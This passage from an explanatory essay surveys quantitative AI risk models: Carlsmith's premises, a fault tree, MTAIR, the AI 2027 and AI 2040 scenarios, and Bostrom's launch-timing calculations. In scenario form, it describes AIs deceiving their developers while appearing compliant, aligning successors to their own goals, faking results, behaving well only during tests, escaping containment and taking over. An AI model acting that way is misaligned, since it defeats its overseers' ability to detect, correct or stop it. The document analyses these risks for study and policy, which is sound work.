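A second such year, with the same two forecasts for that year, would reduce it to about 32%.

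## Scenarios and risk models that combine capability with alignment

Unlike most survey questions, some risk models cover both what AI systems can do and what they would do with that ability. Some of these models cannot represent a link like the one in Christiano's forecasts, where an earlier arrival makes a takeover more likely.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. His argument is about APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, which need not be superintelligent. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or persuasion), make and carry out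 plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities assumes that the premises before it are true. The last column of the table, which applies the distinction between capability and value factors to his premises, is not from Carlsmith.

| Premise | Probability | Kind of factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Capability |
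| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Mostly capability |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Value |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Value |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Both |
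| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value |

Premise 2 is mostly about capability because Carlsmith's main doubt is whether planning and strategic awareness are useful enough, given that collections of specialised tools might do the same work. Premise 5 depends on how capable the systems are and whether people respond in time. Its threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thinks that damage well short of a takeover could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans.

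Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first two premises have a joint probability of 0.52, and the other four reduce that about tenfold. On these numbers, optimism rests mostly on the systems' goals and people's responses, and much less on doubts about the technology. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

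Only premise 1 is about when the systems become possible, and none of the factors about values changes it. The chain also uses a single average of 40% for premise 3, whether APS systems arrive in 2027 or 2069. Carlsmith acknowledges that timing matters, noting that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives, and that rapid gains in capability leave less time to learn from failures.

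This complicates updating the chain. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own forecasts, so someone in 2026 might raise premise 1 to 95% and premise 2 to 100%, which brings the total to 9%. But if they expect APS systems within a couple of years, they should also reconsider premise 3, because Carlsmith's 40% allowed for decades of alignment research before such systems arrived. Raising it to 60% brings the total to 14%.

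*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that can be compared with evidence. One precondition it includes is that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell training from deployment. Some 2026 models partly meet this condition because they often recognise tests, which makes it harder to estimate the probability of premise 3 from their test behaviour.

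### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to its causes. Nuclear engineers, among others, use the method to study how a whole system could fail. An event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of the causes below it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that analysts use fault trees to find critical combinations of failures and to estimate probabilities.

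Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put an AND gate at the top of their tree. A catastrophe occurs if a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and then acts unsafely. The first part requires that:

- recursive self-improvement can produce a superintelligence
- people build a "seed AI" able to start the process
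- containment fails

The second part requires that:

- people fail to make the AI's goals safe
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

All six conditions have to hold, so preventing any one would prevent this kind of catastrophe. The first three are mostly about capability, although containment also depends on human precautions, and the other three are about values. Barrett and Baum treated each condition as either true or false because they thought quantifying them would take much more research.

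The lower branches describe ways of meeting the conditions. A seed AI could be a general intelligence, an emulation of a human brain, or a "self-improvement specialist" that is worse than people at most things but very good at coding and AI research. The specialist most resembles the research agents of 2026. People could try to make the AI's goals safe by mathematical proof, by training the AI as it improves, or in some other way. Each of these three approaches can fail through neglect, bad theory, faulty implementation, interference or something else, either before or during takeoff, which makes 30 points of failure.

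Using the wrong gate can distort a risk estimate as much as using the wrong probability. Barrett and Baum don't know whether safe goals require precautions both before launch and during takeoff, or whether either is enough, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose the precautions before launch fail with probability 0.5 and those during takeoff fail independently with probability 0.6. If either is enough, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both must succeed, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. An analyst who finds the two structures equally plausible would use 0.55, but she couldn't determine which structure is right by improving her estimates of the two failure rates.

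The tree contains no dates, but Barrett and Baum say that the date of the seed AI affects both containment and goal safety. An early one would tend to run on slower hardware, so its takeoff would probably be slower and easier to contain, but people would have had less time to design safe goals. With invented numbers, an early seed AI might escape containment with probability 0.4 and have unsafe goals with probability 0.6, while a late one might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.24 and 0.27, so the late seed AI would be slightly more dangerous even though it is half as likely to have unsafe goals.

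The choice of safety method could also affect when a seed AI is launched. Some researchers first want a mathematical proof that the safety measures work, which could delay the launch. Others would shape the AI's goals by reward and punishment as it learns. That could allow an earlier launch, but it requires a takeoff slow enough for people to take part.

### What experts disagree about

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy applied the model to three points of disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, all on the value side of the tree: whether people can evaluate an AI's values, whether people can create an AI with values they would approve of, and whether an AI would develop such values by itself. The paper found that differences in expert judgement could greatly affect the estimated risk.

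In a hypothetical case, two experts would give the same answer in a survey about dates. They agree that the three capability conditions hold together with probability 0.3, and that nothing could deter a superintelligence. One thinks people will fail to make its goals safe with probability 0.9 and that the superintelligence will fail to correct them with probability 0.9, which gives a risk of 0.24. The other puts these probabilities at 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a risk of 0.06.

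Disagreements about capability can also lead to disagreements about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks people's arguments about AI risk into chains of claims. In one chain, developers build advanced AI gradually, learning more and adding safeguards at each stage. In another, AI doesn't take off quickly, so society has time to notice early signs and respond. People who argue this way infer a better outcome from slower progress. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities on the two sides of a fault tree as though they were independent leaves out that inference.

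### MTAIR and shared causes

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map is a network, which can represent one cause with several effects. Each node is a hypothesis or a quantity. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second.

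*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* explains the part of the network about outcomes, which sets three conditions for a misaligned machine. High-level machine intelligence must exist, people must have failed to align it beforehand, and they must be unable to correct it afterwards. Faster progress makes correction harder because people have less time to notice misbehaviour. It also helps one project gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a leader that grows quickly pulls further ahead of its rivals.

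In MTAIR, the simplest way for a project to gain such an advantage is to outgrow the rest of the world economy. A project that starts at 0.1% of the world economy needs about ten doublings to overtake the rest, assuming the rest stays the same size. That takes two and a half years at one doubling every three months, or ten months at one a month. A one-year lead over competitors would therefore be long enough only at the faster rate. MTAIR treats outgrowing the rest of the economy as an upper bound on the advantage needed, since a project might gain control much sooner by manipulating people.

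Speed of progress therefore affects both halves of the risk. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of decisive advantage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of both | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Multiplying the average probabilities of misalignment and decisive advantage gives 0.12. The correct figure is a third higher because the two tend to occur in the same futures. The higher figure assumes that they are independent once the speed is known. Another shared cause, such as careless management of the leading project, would raise it further.

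The network also includes a machine's willingness to modify itself or design successors, which depends on whether it behaves like an agent with goals. The chance of a very fast takeoff then depends on how feasible those steps are. Neither Carlsmith's chain nor Barrett and Baum's tree has a separate condition for that willingness.

MTAIR also covers disasters that don't require misalignment. A project whose AI does exactly what it is told could use it to seize power, and people using obedient AI systems to compete with each other could destroy most of what they value.

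*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* acknowledges that its logic is too binary, since it leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds where only some systems are aligned. The project designed its software to accept probability estimates, but its main contribution so far is the model's structure. Without those estimates, a policymaker can see that slower progress should help with two problems at once, but not whether it would help more than the same effort put into alignment research. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds analyses of catastrophic AI risk hard to use directly for such decisions.

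### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one path through these possibilities as a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems that do more and more of its research. By mid-2027, Agent-2 and Agent-3 have greatly sped up this research. The company eventually progresses ten times as fast as it would without AI, and it creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Each generation is also harder to supervise, and Agent-4 works against the company while appearing to comply.

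The scenario follows a single storyline until public pressure and evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned force an oversight committee to decide whether to slow down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. American and Chinese superintelligences later negotiate a settlement that looks like peace between the two countries but serves the machines' goals. Robots take over the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in outside researchers. They discover that Agent-4 has been trying to align its successor with itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds more transparent systems, which are less capable at first.

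Salib argues that an AI should fear building a successor with different goals, but Agent-4 has no reason to wait, because it has learned enough about the inner workings of AI systems to pass its own goals on. Its misalignment would delay superintelligence only if people discovered it and stopped Agent-4. Superintelligence arrives in both endings, and the slowdown delays it by only a matter of months, so the systems' goals greatly affect what happens but have very little effect on the date.

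The slowdown is easier because OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind. If the leading company paused for two months and they did not, it would fall behind both.

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues has two endings, which doesn't imply that each is 50% likely. They wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They later stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. *AI 202X*, a post on LessWrong, quotes their warning that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. That ending illustrates how a slowdown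 might help without estimating how often one would.

### The study of AI goals

The project published a separate study of what such systems might want. A company can write a list of goals and train an AI on it, but, as *AI 2027* points out, it can't check whether the training worked. The AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several possibilities for Agent-3:

- It has the goals its developers wrote down.
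- It has the goals its developers intended, which may differ from what they wrote.
- It has a distorted version of either, so it is aligned in some ways and not in others.
- It wants a high score or positive reinforcement.
- It has goals that merely went along with high scores in training, or that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources.

In the scenario, Agent-3 gets a heavily distorted version of its written goals and Agent-4 gets goals of the last of these kinds, according to a passage from the study that S.K., a forum commenter, quotes. The project doesn't claim a consensus for this choice.

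A list like this is more useful than "aligned or misaligned" for forecasting dates as well as outcomes, because different kinds of misalignment could affect research differently. A system whose goal is high scores might fake results, which would slow its developers down once they relied on it. A system whose goal is to gain resources in the long run might do excellent research for years, because good work brings it more trust and computing power. This second system might make superintelligence arrive sooner and still be the more dangerous of the two. A forecaster who applied the same misalignment penalty to both would get at least one date wrong.

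### An agreement to delay until 2040

*AI 2027* was a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, and describes what the project thinks should happen. In its story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it for ten years. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, explains the main steps:

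1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit, so neither has to trust the other.
3. From the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human minds. They keep these in secure data centres and put them to work on alignment.
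5. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the systems are aligned, they hand over ultimate control of things such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives each country time to become confident in its systems' safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners. The economy would still change drastically during that time. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic output roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

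In MTAIR, faster AI progress makes misalignment more likely, while in *AI 2040*, progress on alignment largely determines when superintelligence arrives. The scenario uses 2040 partly because that date makes a better story. A contributor to the scenario writes that if the trusted AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them until 2100.

That patience applies only after the handover. Before then, the contributor wants the countries to finish within a decade or two, mainly because agreements between governments break down. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. A country might also be using hidden chips to train a dangerous AI. The project estimates that this would take more than a decade with 1.5% of the country's chips. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and eventually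 a few scattered computers might be enough to train one.

The likelihood of such an agreement is a separate question. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests. China has a reason to agree, since an enforced tie is better for it than losing. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, have criticised the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Their objection is to the project's view of the outcome, and it does not depend on when they expect superintelligence to arrive without an agreement.

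### Why one model needs both

Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive early or late, and that its chance of being misaligned is 0.4 if it arrives early and 0.1 if it arrives late. The total risk of misalignment is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

Now suppose an agreement moves 0.2 of the probability from early to late arrival:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

The agreement lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, or about a quarter. A model that treats arrival date and alignment as independent would use 0.25 for both early and late arrival, so its total risk would stay at 0.25 however long the delay. Someone using this model would conclude that the agreement only changes the arrival date.

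The independent model is also wrong about what to prepare for, even before any agreement:

| | Joint model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Early and aligned | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Early and misaligned | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Late and aligned | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Late and misaligned | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Both columns give the same chance of early arrival and the same chance of misalignment. But in the joint model, 80% of the misalignment risk comes from early arrival, so precautions that take decades to prepare would be too late for most of it.

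The gain from delay depends on why late arrival is safer. The calculation assumes that the futures an agreement delays become as safe as those where superintelligence would have come late anyway. If nobody used the extra time for alignment research, the delayed futures might keep their 0.4 risk, and the total risk would still be 0.25. If the extra time reduced their risk by half as much as assumed, it would fall to 0.25 and the total to 0.22. For this reason, *AI 2040* has billions of AI systems work on alignment during its pause. Models of delay address whether the gain outweighs the downsides of waiting.

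Dependence in the other direction can hide the benefit of delay altogether, because people may slow down when they find alignment hard, as OpenAI did on a small scale in 2026. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that people delay superintelligence 80% of the time if it is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. Delay lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.4 if alignment is hard, and from 0.1 to 0.05 if it is easy. Delay helps in both cases, yet the average risk is 0.33 in the delayed futures and 0.20 in the others, because alignment is hard in most of the delayed futures. A survey that found experts more worried about late arrival than early arrival would therefore not show that they thought delay was harmful.

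A single early-or-late split is crude, and alignment work and capability keep changing together. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* presents a quantitative model of what it calls the oversight race, meant as a proof of concept for part of an early-warning system. Such a model can show whether oversight is keeping up at each moment, which suits gradual change better than two fixed risks.

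A single formula may not cover every danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that misalignment, harmful use by people, organisational failure and competition may have different causes and need different safeguards, even though they interact. An agreement that lowered the risk of misalignment could raise the risk of conflict between the countries that signed it. The 0.19 above is a probability of misalignment, not of catastrophe, and would not include that risk of conflict.

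### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Multiplying many probabilities can produce a low number almost automatically. If a person is reluctant to assign any premise a probability above 80%, three premises together get at most about 51%, six get 26% and twelve get 7%. Dividing an argument into more steps can therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

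People also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of a later one. By premise 5, Carlsmith's reader has to imagine a world where power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. If she pictures today's systems instead, she will probably underestimate the chance of further escalation. For example, if two premises each have a probability of 0.5, but the second rises to 0.8 when the first is true, their joint probability is 0.4. Someone who forgets to update the second would get 0.25.

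Carlsmith tried to check for this by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was used to the original numbers and deliberately made the two versions consistent. It would be better to have different people estimate each version separately. He also notes that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, so their product is a lower bound on the risk he is estimating. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because a short argument can hide conditions that must all hold.

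His sensitivity tests are more informative than the agreement between the two versions. The answer ranged from roughly 1% to 40% when he used low and high values for the premises. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Whether vivid stories make it look too large

A detailed story can have the opposite effect. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. A second group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, gave a higher probability on average, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

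If the race ending in *AI 2027* depended on ten developments, each with a 0.8 chance given the ones before, the whole story would have an 11% chance. Human extinction could be more likely than that, because other stories can end the same way. But how convincing each step feels is a poor guide to how likely the ending is. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He adds that he and most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI.

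Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing a detailed story makes authors notice questions they would otherwise miss and lets readers check later who was right. An estimate of a 5% risk by 2070 offers far fewer chances to check. For example, the project used METR's findings at Anthropic to compare the actual speed-up from AI research with the speed-up in its scenario. That comparison tested the scenario's capability path but provided much less evidence about whether Agent-4 would have the goals it has in the story.

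Reading several scenarios can also reduce the influence of any one. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five, ranging from a new slump in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, and recommends that governments test policies against all of them. The scenarios need not be equally likely, so a reader still has to assign a probability to each. To use the link between date and alignment, the reader would also have to estimate the risk of misalignment separately for each scenario.

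## Models of how long to wait for better-aligned systems

Forecasters and risk modellers try to predict when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be, whereas a decision model treats the launch date as a choice. Technical progress sets the earliest date developers could launch such a system, and progress on alignment determines how much they would gain by waiting longer.

### A simple waiting model

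The following model is an invented illustration, much simpler than the published ones. Suppose that a launch today would end in catastrophe with probability r, and that safety research lowers this risk at a steady rate k. After T years the risk is r·e^(−kT). Waiting costs m a year, because people die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured and because some other disaster may come first. The total expected loss is

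r·e^(−kT) + m·T

The best time to launch is when one more year of research would lower the risk by exactly as much as the year costs. That gives

T = (1/k)·ln(kr/m)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With r at 0.2 and m at 0.01, the results are:

| k | Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% of what remains | None | 20% |
| 0.3 | 26% of what remains | 6 years | 3.3% |
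| 2 | 86% of what remains | 1.8 years | 0.5% |

When k is 0.05, the first year of waiting would lower the risk by about one percentage point, which at most offsets the loss from a year's delay, and later years would lower it by even less. When k is 2, research removes nearly all the risk in under two years, so waiting longer gains little. The optimal wait is longest, at a little over seven years, when k is about 0.14. Someone who thinks safety research barely works and someone who thinks it works very quickly can therefore both favour an early launch.

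Much of the ethical disagreement is about m. Someone who counts only people alive today will set m fairly high, because some of those people die each year, while someone who cares mainly about future generations will count little except the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation. If that chance puts m at 0.001, the best wait when k is 0.3 rises from 6 years to almost 14.

### Bostrom's calculation

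In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks for the launch date that would be best for people who already exist. He calls this perspective "person-affecting" and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die within a few decades without it.

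He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. For a choice between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk x raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

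This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% figure comes mostly from the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. Bostrom says, in replies to readers of the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily and that it would be misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk acceptable.

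He then lets the launch date vary. In the notation above, with d for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and s for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), the best wait is

T = (1/k)·ln(r(d + k)/(d − s))

or zero if that is negative. Some of his results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
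| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As in the simple model, the wait is shorter when safety progress is slow or fast than when it is moderate. In this version, the risk at which it becomes best to launch depends only on the speed of progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, it is best to wait until it reaches about 3%. A higher starting risk only lengthens the wait.

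Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions. If people discount future years by 3% annually, 40 years of life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33. Life after a successful launch is then worth less than twice an ordinary life, rather than 35 times as much. With no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%, and above that it is best never to launch. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to about 72%.

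In a further version, he adds that each extra year matters less to someone who already has many, which makes people more cautious. If risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then 1.1 years from a starting risk of 20% and 8.4 years from a starting risk of 50%. People would still launch with a remaining risk of about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

### How fast people are dying

Bostrom represents 40 remaining years of life by a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But he also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. Both figures can be right, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The constant rate moves many of those deaths forward, so it overstates deaths during the next few years of waiting by a factor of about three.

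Using a death rate of 0.76% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait for a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The correction is also smaller in the version with discounting and a better life after launch, where it changes an immediate launch to a wait of about two years, because each year of delay deprives people of a year of better life as well as causing deaths. Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. His broad finding that very long waits are best only in special cases is less affected by this change than the recommendations to launch at once.

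### Why he favours speed first and a pause later

The models so far assume that people could launch AGI today and that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom's more realistic version has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can examine the actual system and use it in their work, and then to slow as the easiest problems run out. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on.

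Suppose the starting risk is 20%, and AGI is five years away with safety improving by 5% a year until then. Five years of Phase 1 cut the risk by less than a quarter. The first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut it nearly in half. If people can't change when AGI arrives, they do best to pause for about nine months once it does. If they can, they do best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. These are the two plans, with risks worked out from Bostrom's rates:

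| | Default pace, then pause | Fastest pace, then pause |
|---|---|---|
| Time until launch | 5.8 years | 1.3 years |
| Risk at launch | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Chance that a person alive today survives the launch, at a 2.5% death rate | 78% | 87% |
| The same, at a 0.76% death rate | 87% | 89% |

The fast plan adds one percentage point of risk and saves four and a half years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With the lower death rate, the fast plan is still better, but by so little that a slightly different guess about safety progress would reverse the result.

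Bostrom's advice depends on an assumed surge in safety progress. Jan Leike expects alignment research to become harder once models do things people don't understand. If he is right, Phase 1 may be the more productive time for safety work, and rushing through it would waste the best opportunity. The advice also depends on the pause happening. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, for a total of 25 days, both times in response to incidents. A developer that rushed through Phase 1 and then skipped the pause would reach AGI sooner and launch it at a higher risk than under either plan.

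Bostrom also considers the case where people don't know the risk but can run tests. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In the five-year scenario, starting from complete uncertainty among seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, because people no longer delay safe systems as long as dangerous ones. Tests are an advantage in both cases if developers act on the results. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass too often, and the rule would then lead people to launch too early.

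### Objections to counting only people alive today

Jan Kulveit, in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and he thinks its implications are worth working out. He adds that people also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. This argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died, which Bostrom agrees belongs in an analysis he has yet to do.

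Another commenter, habryka, argues that the choice of whose interests to count already determines the answer. By the same reasoning, he says, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that philosophers routinely work out what follows from different theoretical positions, and that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka maintains that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

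A reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch, by Bostrom's formula, fell from about 19% to about 6%. The wait grows so much because life expectancy changes very little around the date that maximizes it, so people can wait much longer while giving up little of it. A modest concern for the future is therefore enough to overturn the advice to hurry, even for someone who accepts everything else in the model.

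The model also treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20% of people. Anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second case could rebuild.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Consent is a separate requirement from a good expected outcome, which is why a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if it would probably lengthen the patient's life. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that somebody can analyse the consequences of an operation without deciding who should make the choice.

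Haggstrom also worries that policymakers might take the paper as advice, despite its disclaimers. Marginal Revolution's post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) announced the paper and quoted its abstract, which states the person-affecting restriction, but a reader could easily remember only the surgery analogy.

Other readers questioned the options that Bostrom compares. Some would consider it worse than death if a launch left most people alive but under the permanent control of a few. Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does model this second possibility, in which people would lose less by waiting. If the death rate before launch fell to 1 in 1,400, and people discounted the future at only 1.5% a year, the best pause starting from a 50% risk could be as long as 15 years.

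### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

People who count future generations usually reach a different conclusion, based on an argument Bostrom helped to develop. In a 2003 paper he argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, because extinction would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay of some decades would postpone that value only slightly. Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, rely on this argument when they call for slower AI development.

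Critics within that movement say the argument is less utilitarian than it looks. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but an AI that did so might go on to build a civilisation of its own. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all well-being, whatever the species, has to ask how good that civilisation would be. Anyone who treats its value as zero has to show that AI systems would not be conscious or would have little well-being. Otherwise, they are valuing the human species for its own sake. The critics accept that someone could defend this claim about AI well-being, or argue that a takeover would lead to enormous suffering, but they say that advocates of delay rarely do either. They also point out that later generations will replace everyone alive today anyway, and few people consider that a catastrophe.

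One reply is that a civilisation of AI systems might be worth much less than a human one, and nobody has shown otherwise. The critics answer that it might also be worth more. How good the average case has to be for their objection to succeed is easy to calculate. If a future under human control is worth 1 and a future under AI control is worth v, then lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains

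0.01 × (1 − v)

If v is 0.9, the gain is a tenth of what the standard argument assumes. But a tenth of a vast future is still worth far more than the value lost in a few decades of delay. The objection defeats the utilitarian case for delay only if the average value of v is very close to 1 or above it.

Other defenders of delay concede that their reasons are not purely utilitarian. They want human civilisation to continue, and they expect their descendants to share far more of their values than an AI would. Critics respond that developers train AI on human writing, so it may also share many of those values. How many it shares depends partly on alignment. Both sides would value the future more if the AI's goals were close to human ones, but they might see no value in it if the AI pursued only high scores.

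If the future counts equally either way, the decision depends on the people alive now, and the critics think that favours speed. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or 7.6% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year pause. If the pause lowered the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would save only 1% of people on average. This comparison favours speed because it assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all those deaths, although new treatments take years to reach everyone. On the same assumption, a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point for each year it lasts. Some defenders of delay accept this arithmetic but expect a larger reduction, so they disagree with the critics about how fast safety research works, which is k in the simple model.

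### Who chooses the date

No single person decides how long to wait, and people who share the same ethical view can still prefer different waits. In Bostrom's basic formula, with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, would shorten the wait.

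Developers may accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Binder posted in 2021, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who want to survive should gamble even more. Sharing a safety technique therefore does not always reduce the risk to humanity, because a developer might respond to a safer system by launching earlier.

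Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses his two-phase model favours. A government or an international agreement could enforce a longer pause, but he warns that this might also push development into military or secret projects, give a state dangerous powers, or turn into a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly once it ended. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

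### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is about making such a choice possible. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He names three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves.
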